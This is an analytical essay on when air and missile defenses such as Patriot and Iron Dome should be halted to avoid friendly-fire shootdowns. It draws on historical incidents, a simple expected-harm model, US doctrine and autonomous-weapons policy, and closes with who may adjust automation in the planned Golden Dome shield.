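| 1 hour | 0.0034 seconds | 7 meters |
| 8 hours | 0.0275 seconds | 55 meters |
| 20 hours | 0.0687 seconds | 137 meters |
| 100 hours | 0.3433 seconds | 687 meters |

After a battery had run for about 20 hours, the area had moved so far that a Scud would fall outside it, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

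Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and reset its clock to zero. Restarting every eight hours would have taken the battery offline for at most four and a half minutes a day, or about 0.3 percent of the time. Six batteries were protecting Dhahran's airfields and ports, so commanders could have staggered the restarts.

They didn't know they needed to. The Army learned of the drift on 11 February, from Israeli data, and released corrected software five days later. On 21 February it warned users about "very long run times" but didn't specify how many hours, because officials assumed nobody would run a battery for that long. The new software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

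Reluctance to stop the system had also hidden the problem. American commanders had portable recorders that could have captured how their Patriots were performing, but didn't connect them because they feared causing a shutdown. The Army learned of the problem because the Israelis used theirs. A rule that made Patriot harder to halt could have made things worse at Dhahran by discouraging restarts, so any such rule needs an exception for planned maintenance.

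### The limits on Patriot after the 2003 shootdowns

The limits that commanders put on Patriot in Iraq in 2003 are the nearest thing to a wartime test of a system-wide halt. They put launchers on standby after the loss of the Tornado on 22 March, then gave the Air Force a veto over every shot after the loss of the F/A-18 on 2 April. According to Hawley, the veto covered even self-defense, so crews could no longer rely on the exception that still applies under weapons hold. In his view, this effectively took Patriot "out of the fight".

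Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* describes a milder rule than Hawley's, saying that commanders barred crews from putting their launchers in fully automatic modes. Crews could still have approved shots by hand, so that rule alone would only have slowed them down. Hawley's version could have stopped a battery from firing at a missile headed straight for it. Both rules may have applied at once.

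#### Whether a missile went unengaged

The standby rule does not seem to have let anything through. Boese reports in *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* that Patriots destroyed nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in the campaign, and that an American spokesperson had counted six by 24 March. If both counts are right and Patriot fired nothing after 2 April, as Hawley says, crews destroyed the other three while some launchers were on standby. One missile did get through in that period, injuring two people in Kuwait City on 29 March. Stutz (2003), in the Army news report *Patriot missiles shield Arabian Peninsula*, says it got through because it flew under the radar, so a battery on full alert would presumably have missed it too.

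Hawley writes that under the stricter rule of April there were no more Patriot launches in the campaign and, "luckily", no more ballistic missiles to shoot. Central Command told Boese that batteries had not fired at six Iraqi missiles because of where the missiles were predicted to land, but it gave no dates. No missile is known to have hit something because the Air Force had withheld approval, though there is no public launch-by-launch list that would rule this out.

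A halt that does no harm often looks like this, and it is little evidence of how safe the rule was. Patriots had engaged nine missiles in roughly the first two weeks. If Iraq had kept up that pace, another four or five would have arrived in the week before Baghdad fell, and each would have required a call to the Air Force with perhaps a minute or two to spare. Some of those calls might have succeeded, but this was never tested.

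The quiet weeks also don't prove that the rule protected friendly aircraft. No Patriot shot down another jet, but the false missile tracks that led to the F/A-18 pilot's death might not have recurred anyway, and the Army was changing how pilots and batteries used IFF. Two shootdowns in two weeks are too few to predict how many more there would have been without the rule.

#### How long the limits lasted

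Some units kept their launchers on standby even after the invasion. Engineers eventually replaced this practice with a setting called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011). It prevents the system from firing at a track until an operator explicitly consents. This gives crews the second look they wanted from standby, without the hazard that led to the loss of the F/A-18.

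Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar Air Force restrictions on firing were still in place. This is hard to reconcile with the Joint Chiefs' doctrine of the same year, which normally delegates the authority to engage ballistic missiles to the unit. Perhaps the Air Force kept the formal authority but delegated it to crews in advance for certain targets, or perhaps the restrictions applied only in some regions. Either arrangement would be much looser than the April 2003 rule.

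### Pauses for friendly and civil aircraft

The wars in Ukraine, Israel and the Gulf in 2025 and 2026 should provide better tests, because defenders faced large attacks while friendly aircraft were flying. But there seems to be no confirmed public case from these wars in which a commander paused a defense to protect a friendly aircraft or an airliner and an attack got through.

One reason is that governments can keep airliners away instead. Ukraine closed its airspace to civil flights when Russia invaded in 2022, and Qatar closed its own shortly before Iran attacked Al Udeid in June 2025. The defenders then had no need to hold fire to protect airliners. Military aircraft are harder to keep away because they are usually fighting the same attack, as the American jets over Kuwait were in March 2026.

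Secrecy is probably another reason. A government that admitted pausing its defenses every time its jets came home would be telling the enemy when to attack. The state of the defenses may remain secret even when a death is made public. On 18 July 2026, an attack on Muwaffaq Salti Air Base in Jordan killed First Lieutenant Tyler James Feehan, who served in an American air defense battalion. According to the U.S. Army's *DoW announces death of USASMDC Soldier in Jordan* (2026), the incident was under investigation. The defenses may have fired and missed, been overwhelmed, or held fire. It would be wrong to attribute his death to a halt without knowing which happened.

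### The halts that left no inquiry

Armed forces investigate when people die, but nobody writes a report about a ship that patrols for a month with its gun in manual and meets no missile. By Brindel's account, manual was normal on the *Stark*, so keeping the gun in manual did no harm on any earlier patrol without an attack.

Suppose commanders order 1,000 halts in a war. A real attack arrives during ten of them, and two of those attacks kill someone. Inquiries will describe only those two halts. Some of the other 998 may have saved a friendly aircraft, but the pilot will have landed without knowing it. A commander therefore cannot judge how dangerous it is to halt a defense by adding up the deaths in the known cases.

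There is also an opposite bias, because wrong halts are harder to discover than mistaken shootdowns. A mistaken shootdown leaves wreckage that usually has to be explained, because the victims belong to the defender's own side or to an airline. When a missile gets past a defense that somebody had stopped, people outside the unit may assume that the interceptors missed. If it lands in an empty field, there may be no inquiry. A few wrong halts may have been counted as ordinary failures of air defense, and the secrecy around these cases makes them hard to find.

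Exercises could supply some of the missing numbers, because the organizers know which tracks are real. Exercises have already exposed wrong shots. A spokesperson told Boese that Patriot had targeted friendly aircraft twice in a March 2000 exercise, and that simulated engagements of friendly forces occurred again in April 2002. Organizers could also count the attackers that got through while a crew held fire to protect a friendly jet. In real wars, the services would have to log every halt, including those that made no difference, and compare the logs with radar recordings afterward.

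## Weighing a wrong halt against a wrong shot

To set a rule for when a crew should halt, someone has to decide how many missed attacks are as bad as one lost airliner, even with complete logs of how often each mistake happens. A small model makes that comparison explicit. It is only an illustration and doesn't come from any army's manual, and most of the numbers in the examples are invented.

### One doubtful track

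Suppose that a crew has reached the last useful moment to fire at a track, and must either let the shot go ahead or halt it. The choice depends on six quantities:

- *q*, the chance that the track is hostile
- *h*, the chance that the shot destroys a hostile object
- *f*, the chance that the shot destroys a friendly object
- *L*, the harm if an attack gets through, counted here in lives
- *F*, the harm if the defense destroys a friendly object
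- *c*, the cost of the interceptor, in the same units

If the crew halts, the expected harm is *qL*, because people die only if the track was hostile. If the crew fires, the attack may still get through, which adds *q*(1 − *h*)*L*. The shot may also destroy something friendly, which adds (1 − *q*)*fF*, and it uses up an interceptor, which adds *c*. Comparing the two totals, halting is better when

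*qhL* < (1 − *q*)*fF* + *c*

The left side is the number of lives the shot can be expected to save, and the right side is what it can be expected to cost. Solving for *q* gives a threshold:

*q*\* = (*fF* + *c*)/(*hL* + *fF*)

The crew should halt if the chance that the track is hostile is below *q*\*, and fire if it is above. When the threshold is low, the crew should fire even if an attack is unlikely, and halt only on strong evidence that the track is friendly. Slight doubt is enough to halt when the threshold is high.

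The threshold depends heavily on how many lives each mistake would put at risk. If the shot is equally likely to destroy either kind of object (*h* = *f*) and the interceptor's cost is ignored (*c* = 0), the threshold is *F*/(*L* + *F*). When the track is either a missile threatening 20 people or a jet carrying two, the threshold is 2/22, or about 9 percent, so the crew would have to be at least 91 percent sure that the track was friendly before halting. When the track is either a drone threatening 10 people or an airliner carrying 176, as Flight 752 did, the threshold is 176/186, or about 95 percent. The crew would then be justified in halting if it saw little more than a 5 percent chance that the track was an airliner.

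Both examples are air defense, but the argument for harder halts works well for the missile and the jet and fails badly for the drone and the airliner. How hard a weapon should be to halt therefore depends on what the target might be and how much doubt there is about it. Calling the weapon "defensive" doesn't settle the question.

### What moves the threshold

The threshold for firing depends heavily on the chance of a hit, which experts dispute. The Conversation reports an Israeli claim that Iron Dome destroyed 92 percent of the rockets and mortar shells it engaged, while one American analyst estimated 30 to 40 percent and another put the rate below 10 percent. If the defense would hit the jet 90 percent of the time, a 92 percent chance of hitting the missile leaves the threshold at about 9 percent. The threshold rises to about 20 percent if the chance of hitting the missile is 35 percent,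 and to about 47 percent if it is 10 percent. Crews whose weapon seldom stops missiles but reliably destroys jets therefore have a much better reason to halt than crews who trust the 92 percent figure.

The harm of a wrong shot is also uncertain, because a crew that doubts a track is hostile usually doesn't know what else it could be. Suppose that, if the track isn't hostile, there is a 95 percent chance that nothing is there, a 4 percent chance that it is a two-person jet and a 1 percent chance that it is the airliner with 176 people aboard. Then *F* averages 1.84 lives, and the airliner accounts for 1.76 of them. Against a missile threatening 20 people, the threshold is about 8 percent. If the government closes the airspace to civil flights, which rules out the airliner, the threshold drops to about 0.4 percent.

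A second battery has the opposite effect. If it has a 70 percent chance of stopping whatever this crew lets through, halting exposes an average of 6 people to the missile instead of 20. The threshold for the missile and the jet rises from 9 to 25 percent, so crews can halt more readily where defenses overlap.

A crew can also wait and check before the last useful moment. Suppose there is time for two shots, each with a 70 percent chance of hitting, and a check would use up the time for one of them. Checking would then lower the chance of stopping the missile from 91 to 70 percent. If the track is equally likely to be a missile or a jet, giving up the second shot adds about 2.1 deaths on average, while the check can prevent at most 0.9, so the crew should fire at once. If the track is equally likely to be the drone or the airliner, firing at once would lead to about 80 deaths on average, halting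 to 5, and checking first to 1.5.

In their 2017 doctrine, the Joint Chiefs of Staff want crews to take every opportunity "within tactical timelines" to clear up doubts about a track before firing. That is plainly right for the airliner. For the missile and the jet, the time limit matters a great deal, because a check that makes the crew miss their chance to fire may lead to more deaths than it prevents.

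### Halting the whole battery

For a system-wide halt, let *a* be the number of attacks the crew can expect before someone lifts it, and *w* the number of wrong shots the defense would otherwise have taken. The halt is better when

*ahL* < *wfF* + (*a* + *w*)*c*

If *h* again equals *f* and *c* is zero, the comparison is between *aL*, the lives the halt exposes to attack, and *wF*, the lives it protects from the defense itself.

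Suppose that in a heavy raid ten missiles arrive in an hour, each threatening 20 people, while 20 two-person jets are flying nearby. Each jet has a 1 in 500 chance of being fired on by the defense, about 40 times the rate per flight in Iraq in 2003. Suppose also that on a quiet night there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that one such missile attacks, while 50 airliners pass, each with a one in a million chance of being fired on.

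| | Heavy raid, one hour | Quiet night, halt that takes an hour to lift | Quiet night, halt that a watchful crew can lift in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that meet no defense | 10 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Lives exposed to attack | 200 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Wrong shots prevented | 0.04 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| Lives protected from the defense | 0.08 | 0.0088 | 0.0088 |
| Better choice | Keep firing | Keep the defense on | Halt |

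The result for the raid is lopsided enough to hold despite large errors. Even if every jet were an airliner, the halt would protect about 7 lives and expose 200. For comparison, Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that Patriots launched an average of more than 31 interceptors a day over 39 days of war with Iran. If crews fired two at each target, all the batteries together engaged about 16 targets a day, so ten missiles in an hour at one battery would be an exceptionally heavy raid.

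The choice is closer on the quiet night, and it depends on how quickly the crew can restore the defense. The last column assumes that they can do so in time for nine attacks out of ten. A crew at the console of an Aegis ship might manage that by turning a key, but a crew that had packed up its radar could not. Nor could a crew that didn't know an attack was coming, as on the *Stark* and the *Hanit*. If a quiet sky is the only reason to halt, it is therefore better to keep the radar and crew watching and require someone's consent before each shot than to switch the defense off.

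A fault in the battery can make halting the better choice even during the raid. If the software mistook all 20 jets for missiles, the defense would endanger 40 people in the air while protecting 200 on the ground, and on those numbers it should keep firing. But software that bad would probably also miss many of the real missiles. If the chance of hitting a missile fell below a fifth of the chance of hitting a jet, halting would save more lives.

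### When halting a strike costs more than a delay

The same formula works for offense if *L* becomes the harm that a halted strike would allow. Suppose that an air force plans to bomb a hangar, and that waiting a day to confirm its location would allow an expected 0.1 deaths. If the building is actually an apartment block, the bomb would kill 20 people. The threshold is 20/20.1, or 99.5 percent, so the air force should halt at the first real doubt. This is the usual stop-launch asymmetry, and it arises because delay would do little expected harm.

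Now suppose a pilot has found what looks like a truck-mounted launcher about to fire a missile that would kill 20 people. If it isn't a launcher, it is a fuel truck with two people inside. The threshold is 9 percent, the same as for the battery deciding whether to shoot at the missile in flight. Halting the strike would lose the chance to prevent the launch, because the missile would be gone before anyone could repeat the order.

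A good missile defense lets the attacking side be more careful about what it bombs. If the defense would stop 80 percent of the launcher's missiles, halting the strike exposes an average of 4 people instead of 20, and the pilot's threshold rises to 33 percent. If the truck is also parked in a street where the strike would kill 30 people, the threshold rises to 88 percent.

In American doctrine, the Joint Chiefs of Staff prefer to destroy missiles before launch. They advise commanders to delegate authority in advance so that forces can quickly attack targets that are exposed only briefly, such as mobile launchers. In exceptional circumstances, a force that cannot coordinate with other units may still attack an unplanned target if the overall commander approves. The force's commander then accepts a greater risk of hitting friendly troops, as an air defense commander does in a mass raid.

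Some defensive shots can wait. A reconnaissance drone circling a base may do harm by sending back pictures, but a crew that halts a shot at it can usually fire ten minutes later. Halting then only delays the shot, so the crew should be as ready to halt as the air force with its hangar.

### What American doctrine puts first

In their 2017 doctrine, the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that when many enemy aircraft and cruise missiles attack at once, a commander may have to rely on weaker identification and run a higher risk of friendly fire to reduce the chance that one of them gets through. In the model, a mass attack makes any given unknown track more likely to be hostile, so *q* is more often above the threshold.

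They add that the attackers may be carrying weapons of mass destruction, which could drastically lower the threshold. If a missile has a 99 percent chance of threatening 20 people and a 1 percent chance of threatening 10,000, it threatens about 120 on average. The threshold then falls to under 2 percent when the target could be either a missile or a two-person jet, and from 90 percent to about 60 when it could be either a missile or the airliner. A commander therefore needs an honest estimate of how likely such a warhead is, because always assuming the worst produces a rule under which crews almost never halt.

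The second judgment is about wreckage from the missile and the interceptor, which can fall on people below, possibly in a country that has no part in the war. In their guidance on planning missile defense across regions, the Joint Chiefs write that "defense effectiveness should take primacy over debris mitigation", since failing to intercept will probably do more damage. They base this on the principle of giving priority to the actions that save the most lives.

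Expected deaths from debris belong in *c*, because debris can kill people whether or not the target is hostile. Suppose that wreckage from a shot over a city would kill 0.1 people on average, and that *h* and *f* are both 0.8. The threshold for the missile and the jet rises only from 9.1 to 9.7 percent, so the doctrine is right that debris should rarely stop a shot at a missile heading for a crowded place. But if a rocket is falling toward open ground and would kill only 0.01 people on average, shooting it down over the city does more harm than good, even if the rocket is certainly hostile.

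This guidance gives little support for firing at doubtful tracks, because it compares debris with a missile that the defense has already recognized and leaves open what to do if the object may be an airliner. Elsewhere, the same doctrine requires planners of ballistic missile defense to consider falling wreckage, and the factors they should weigh include how built-up the area is and whether to delay the shot.

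### Shooting at machine-gun fire

A wrong shot doesn't always endanger an aircraft. On the night of 25 March 2018, Iron Dome batteries in southern Israel fired interceptors when no rockets were in the air. The Palestinian movement Hamas was holding a live-fire exercise in Gaza, and the system mistook the machine-gun fire for rockets heading toward the Israeli community of Zikim. Gross, in *$1 million worth of Iron Dome missiles fired at nothing*, reported about 20 interceptors at roughly $50,000 each, while Ahronheim (2018), in *IDF says Iron Dome launch in response to gunfire not a malfunction*, reported 10 at the same price. The interceptors blew themselves up after finding no target, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Iron Dome detected machine gun fire across the border, officials say*.

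Brigadier General Zvika Haimovich, who commanded Israel's air defenses, denied that anyone had made an error. He blamed "oversensitivity", and Gross explains that the air force had deliberately made the system more sensitive because of unrest along the border. Haimovich told reporters that the crew had five seconds to decide.

His defense of the crew is reasonable under the model. With no aircraft in danger, *F* is close to zero and the threshold becomes *c*/*hL*. If a government would spend $5 million to save one life, a $50,000 interceptor is worth 0.01 lives. If a rocket aimed at a village with good shelters would kill 0.05 people on average, and the interceptor has an 80 percent chance of stopping it, the threshold is 25 percent. A crew watching something that moved like a rocket could easily put the chance that it was one above 25 percent.

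But the launches also set off sirens that sent thousands of people to shelters shortly before midnight. Gross points out that repeated false alarms may lead people to ignore the next siren. That would make *L* larger in a later attack, because fewer people would be under cover.

Zitun's *Iron Dome system triggered due to 'system oversensitivity'* reports that Haimovich also said he would intercept things in quiet times that he would leave alone in an emergency. Although an object is more likely to be hostile during a war, an interceptor is also more valuable then, because the crew may need it an hour later. In March 2018 he was not worried about running out.

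### What an interceptor is worth now

American commanders have to worry about running out of interceptors. In July 2026, Stars and Stripes (2026) reported an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, that the United States had between 759 and 827 Patriot interceptors left, about a third of what it had before the war with Iran. They would last less than four weeks at the average rate crews fired them in that war. The stock of THAAD interceptors had fallen from 452 to between 234 and 278.

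Money can't quickly replace used interceptors. The United States received 172 new Patriot interceptors in fiscal year 2026, according to Axios' *Iran war drives multi-year missile defense gap* (2026), after using more than 1,000 against Iran. CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* estimates that Patriot and THAAD stocks will need three years or more to recover. The purchase price is therefore a poor guide to *c*, and the number of lives the same interceptor could have saved later is a better one.

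Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the defense will run out of interceptors, and that the one fired today would have had an 80 percent chance of stopping a later missile aimed at 20 people. Firing it today would then lose an average of 3.2 lives later (0.2 × 0.8 × 20). With *h* and *f* at 0.8, the threshold for firing in the example of the missile and the jet rises from 9 percent to 27 percent. If a missile threatens only three people, firing on average saves 2.4 lives now but loses 3.2 later, so the crew should hold fire even if they are certain it is hostile. They should use another weapon against it if they have one, and get the three people under cover.

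Scarcity thus gives defenders a reason to halt more often, for the sake of the defense itself. Park, who studies missile defense at CSIS, warns in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* that low stocks may force the United States and its partners to take more risks with interceptions. In 2017, the Joint Chiefs of Staff advised planners to set stock levels at which the firing rules change, and suggested using fighters against aircraft where ground-based interceptors must be saved for ballistic missiles.

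How high to set *c* depends on whose later needs count. A report by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, found that the Pentagon had less than 10 percent of the interceptors it would need for a long war with China, according to Defense One. Ukraine is already less able to stop Russian ballistic missiles because it lacks Patriot interceptors. In AP's *U.S. Patriot missile stocks in Europe 'beyond critical' due to Iran war* (2026), a U.S. defense official and a NATO official called the American shortage in Europe "beyond critical." A battery commander in the Gulf who thinks only of the Gulf will fire more freely than one who must also leave interceptors for Europe and the Pacific, and no one can use a formula to decide which of them is right.

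### Whether lives can be added up

An obvious objection to the model is that it treats deaths as interchangeable. Some philosophers deny that 20 deaths are worse than two in any simple sense, since no one person suffers 20 deaths. A more common view is that killing someone is worse than failing to stop someone else from killing. The enemy kills the victims of a missile that gets through, whereas the battery's crew kills the people aboard an airliner it shoots down.

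Giving extra weight to deaths that the defense causes brings the second view into the model. If each such death counts ten times as much as a death from a missed attack, the threshold rises from 9 to 50 percent for the missile and the jet, but only from 95 to 99 percent for the drone and the airliner. The objection therefore matters most for military aircraft, where the case for hard halts looked strongest.

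One reason to weigh a wrong halt more heavily than a wrong shot is that military pilots have accepted some risk of friendly fire as part of their job, while people asleep in a town have accepted no comparable risk. A pilot might reasonably reply that they accepted that risk on the assumption that the crew would try hard to identify them.

No track is ever certainly hostile, so a rule never to risk killing an innocent person would forbid every shot. Anyone who accepts air defense therefore accepts some risk of killing innocent people in order to save others from attack, and the remaining disagreement is about how much risk is justified for each life saved.

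It may be fairer to choose the rate by asking what people would want before they knew where they would be. Residents of a city under attack are sometimes in the air and sometimes on the ground in a missile's path, so each has reason to favor the rule that gives them the best overall chance of surviving, which is roughly what the model calculates. This reasoning doesn't help foreign passengers who are only flying over, since they bear the risk of a wrong shot and get almost none of the protection. Defenders owe them more caution than a count of lives would suggest, or at least a closed airspace.

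### When nobody knows the odds

Another difficulty is that a crew rarely knows *q*, because the screen shows a label such as "ballistic missile" rather than a probability. Patriot's record in Iraq can serve as a crude substitute. According to Hawley in Armed Forces Journal, nine of its 11 engagements were against real missiles, so a track that a crew fired at had about an 82 percent chance of being hostile.

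That 82 percent is far above the 9 percent threshold, so by this calculation the crews were right to fire, even at the two friendly aircraft. This conclusion is uncomfortable, and it may misuse the average, because all nine real missiles were ballistic and the only track that crews engaged as a radar-hunting missile was the Tornado. A radar-hunting missile would also have threatened fewer people. If it had endangered only the three soldiers in a control station, the threshold for firing at a possible two-person jet would have been 40 percent. One engagement is too few to estimate how often the radar-hunting label was right, but the label was a poor basis for assuming 82 percent.

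Crews don't always need to know the exact chance of an attack. If they can say only that it is between 30 and 90 percent, they should fire in the case of the missile and the jet, where the threshold is 9 percent, and halt in the case of the drone and the airliner, where it is 95 percent. Another radio call or a second radar is most valuable when the threshold falls inside the range, because the right decision then depends on the exact chance.

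Nobody can do this arithmetic in five seconds, so commanders would have to build it into the limits they set in advance, and revise those limits when civil flights resume or stocks run low. An enemy who learned the limits might send drones along an airline route to make crews hesitate, and the estimate of *q* would then be wrong during the attack.

### Deaths that start a war

The model so far includes only deaths in the aircraft or under the missile, but either mistake could also lead to many more. If an attack kills 20 soldiers, their government may feel it has to retaliate. If a battery destroys another country's airliner, that country may do the same. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that a commander may keep the power to approve shots at a high level so that a subordinate's shot doesn't escalate a conflict by accident.

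Suppose that a mistake has a 1 percent chance of starting a war that kills 10,000 people, which adds 100 expected deaths. If only a missed attack carries that risk, the threshold for the missile and the jet falls from 9 percent to under 2 percent. If only a shootdown carries it, the threshold rises to 84 percent. If both carry it, the threshold is 46 percent, and the 20 and two lives in the original example have little effect on it.

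The risk of escalation can therefore be a reason to make defenses either harder or easier to halt, depending on the situation. During a war that both sides are already fighting hard, failing to intercept one more missile may change little, while shooting down a neutral country's airliner could bring in a new enemy. In a tense peace, intercepting a missile may prevent a war by averting deaths that would prompt retaliation, but shooting down a foreign patrol plane that has strayed off course could start one.

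Launching interceptors when there are no incoming rockets can still add to the danger. After the Iron Dome launches of 2018, an Israeli tank fired at two Hamas positions in Gaza. The Jewish Chronicle reports that the army had acknowledged about 40 minutes after the sirens that there had been no rockets. The army described the tank fire as a response to shooting aimed at Israel, but Gross suggests that it may have mistaken the exercise for an attack. If so, the false alarm wasted interceptors and also helped turn machine-gun practice into an exchange of fire across the border.

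## Who may stop a defense, and ways to make stopping harder

A commander who fears that one mistaken shot could start a war can reserve the power to approve shots. But a headquarters may be too slow to approve a shot at a ballistic missile, so American forces divide this power by type of target. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2017 doctrine, the battery that can hit a ballistic missile decides whether to fire at it, and the crews of short-range weapons decide for cruise missiles and drones. The decision to fire at enemy aircraft normally stays with the officer who runs air defense for a sector, or with someone higher.

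This makes sense because aircraft are slower than ballistic missiles and much more likely to be friendly. But the computer's label can determine who decides. If the system mistakes a jet for a ballistic missile, the crew decides, and the headquarters that knows the flight schedule may not hear about it until afterward.

An Army battery also answers to two commanders. Under the U.S. Army's 2020 manual, Army officers always command its air defense units, while the area air defense commander, usually an Air Force officer, controls their fire. The Army officer can take a battery out of action by moving it or resting its crew. The area air defense commander can restrict what it shoots at, and its permission to fire also comes from that commander, except in self-defense. There are therefore somewhat more ways to stop a battery than to let it fire. In an intense battle, permission to fire may be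 delegated down to the leader of an Avenger team, which fires short-range missiles from a vehicle.

The defense of the United States itself is the main exception to this delegation. The long-range interceptors in Alaska and California may fire only on an explicit order from someone to whom the President has delegated that authority.

For smaller defensive weapons at American bases, the obstacle can be getting authority to fire. A base commander abroad can receive authority to shoot down drones near the base. Inside the country, the U.S. Air Force notes, the commander works under federal law or the standing rules for the use of force and has to coordinate with civil agencies, which may slow the response. In December 2023, drones flew over Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights. The base detected them, but according to Gopalaswamy and Dant it could not establish their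 purpose, and nobody had the authority to act. Making defenses harder to halt would therefore have changed nothing at Langley.

### Centralized, decentralized and cut off

Under centralized control, a unit must ask a higher headquarters for permission to fire at each track, and it holds its fire if it gets no answer. The Joint Chiefs of Staff normally use centralized control for aircraft. Under decentralized control, the unit fires under its standing rules without waiting for permission. Headquarters watches and steps in only when necessary, for example to protect a friendly jet or to keep two batteries from shooting at the same target.

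The same choice exists inside the battery, between the crew and the computer. A battery in automatic mode under decentralized control will fire unless the crew or headquarters objects, but in semi-automatic mode under centralized control, it will fire only if both approve. An army can therefore help prevent wrong halts by changing how headquarters controls the battery, without changing the battery's software.

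A unit that loses all contact with its headquarters moves to what the military calls autonomous operations, meaning that it operates without a headquarters. People may still approve every shot. The unit's commander takes full responsibility for engagements under the rules and orders already received. According to the U.S. Army's 2016 manual, those rules normally stay in force until contact returns, and scheduled changes still take effect on time.

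Cutting a battery's communications therefore does not switch it off, which matters if an enemy is jamming the radio. But a halt ordered afterward will not reach it. Suppose a battery goes to weapons free at midnight during a raid, and its radio fails ten minutes later. The raid ends at 12:30 and friendly jets start coming home at 1:00, but the crew is still allowed to fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. If the original order had said "weapons free until 12:45, then weapons tight," the crew would have switched to the tighter rule without a new order. Putting an end time on every permissive order is a simple safeguard, though it would restrict the crew too much if the raid lasted longer than expected.

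The Iranian crew that shot down Flight 752 in 2020 reportedly could not reach its command center. Iran's rules required approval to fire, and the operator fired without it. An American crew that had lost all contact could have decided for itself whether to fire, but under weapons tight it would still have needed to identify the aircraft as hostile. The American rule keeps a defense working when communications fail, but it relies much more on the crew's judgment.

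### Who may tighten the rules

In the American forces, subordinates may raise an air defense warning level but not lower it. A similar rule would be natural for firing, so that local commanders could make the rules stricter but not looser. Joint Chiefs of Staff doctrine, however, lets the area air defense commander set the weapons control status and delegate that power, and it does not limit a subordinate who receives the power to tightening the status. The plan for a particular operation may add its own limits.

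A "tighten only" rule would bring the stop-launch asymmetry into air defense, with many people able to restrict fire and few able to release it. That seems right for aircraft, since a local commander may know about a returning flight that headquarters has missed. It could be dangerous for ballistic missiles, because a commander who put a battery on weapons hold to protect one airfield might expose a town that another commander was relying on it to defend. Since the doctrine allows separate statuses for aircraft and missiles, an army could let local commanders tighten the aircraft status freely but require them to ask before tightening the missile status.

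An ally's order to halt has even less force. If a coalition's rules seem to conflict with the American right of self-defense, American units follow their own rules while their superiors resolve the conflict. An American crew that believes it is under attack might therefore fire despite an allied commander's order to hold fire.

Authority can also become unclear during a handover. If a radar plane takes over a sector from a ground station, the Joint Chiefs want both of them, and the units below them, to acknowledge the transfer. Otherwise, a crew may ask the wrong headquarters for a halt, or two officers may each assume that the other is watching.

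### Rules that already treat defense separately

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, already has a special rule for defense. The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012, and the January 2023 revision requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive exempts from these reviews human-supervised systems that protect crewed bases, ships or vehicles from attacks too fast or too numerous to handle by hand, as long as the targets are objects and not people. The revision extended this exemption to the defense of uncrewed vehicles and vessels already on operations.

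The exemption for supervised defensive systems makes them easier to approve without making them harder to stop. A system counts as supervised only if its operators can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, even after a malfunction, so a system without a usable halt would not qualify. Any autonomous weapon must also finish its engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator before continuing. A halt that requires two people could probably comply with the policy if both could act in time.

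The exemption also depends on how officials classify a weapon. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued in July that the definitions needed an update, and described a Pentagon push to put AI into weapons without agreement on what "autonomous weapons" meant. The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is supposed to begin operating by October 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports deadlines concerning the command's commander, career fields and purchasing powers, but these do not settle who may stop the weapons.

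In 2023, government experts at United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva agreed that states should, where necessary, limit a weapon's targets and the duration, area and scale of its use, and train its operators. Those limits suit air defense well, since a battery usually guards a known place against a few kinds of target. The experts did not make a separate rule for defensive weapons.

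The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, proposed in 2021 that people be able to intervene and deactivate an autonomous weapon in time. A deliberately slow halt would be hard to reconcile with that proposal, even on a purely defensive system. The Geneva group was due to report to a treaty conference in 2026, but it works by consensus, so a single government can block a text.

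### Golden Dome's adjustable automation

The planned American missile shield raises the question of authority on a much larger scale. At a conference on 14 September 2026, General Guetlein described an approach in which people approve every shot in peacetime and the system automates more as the threat accelerates. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior commanders also see a key role for AI in the command system.

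The case for automation is strongest for interceptors in orbit. In a large attack, sensors might detect hundreds of launches, each within reach of several interceptors for a short time. The system has to match interceptors to missiles, leave some missiles for later layers of the defense, and rule out decoys and debris. Gopalaswamy and Dant argue that a person would not have time to decide on each shot, and they are probably right about an attack of that size.

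They object that nobody has settled who adjusts the automation, who declares that the threat has accelerated, or which shots the system may then take alone and which it must refuse. They also ask what happens when an object looks like both a missile launch and a piece of debris. Guetlein may have answers that he cannot discuss in public. The Pentagon has not disclosed the shield's design, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, the program's vice director, said at a conference in August 2026 that the first large tests were meant to check the software and the links between sensors and weapons. Such tests can show that an order gets through, but they cannot settle who should be able to give it. The program plans larger tests but needs fiscal 2027 funding to hold them.

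The existing rule for homeland defense makes the gap more serious. The system can never become fully automatic if the President's delegate must direct each shot. But if one direction can cover a whole attack, then raising the level of automation is the order to fire, and it could release hundreds of interceptors. Lawyers could also dispute whether that order meets the 1987 requirement for an affirmative human decision before a boost-phase defense opens fire.

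Raising the level should therefore be hard. It could require two officials to agree and two different kinds of sensor to detect the attack. It is harder to decide who should be able to lower it. If any officer could return the whole shield to human approval, one frightened or deceived person could cripple it during a raid. If only the official who raised the level could lower it, a faulty system might keep firing while staff looked for that person. It would be safer to let several officers stop automatic fire at one doubtful group of objects, such as launches from a civilian space center, while the rest of the shield kept working. The higher level could also lapse every ten minutes unless an authorized official renewed it, so a forgotten alert would end on its own.

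Gopalaswamy and Dant point to Israel's Home Front Command. Officials there wrote and rehearsed the rules in advance, so a radar detection can trigger a public warning within seconds without human approval. This is a good model for preparing rules but a weaker argument for automatic fire, because a false siren sends people to shelters, while a false launch could destroy someone's rocket or satellite.

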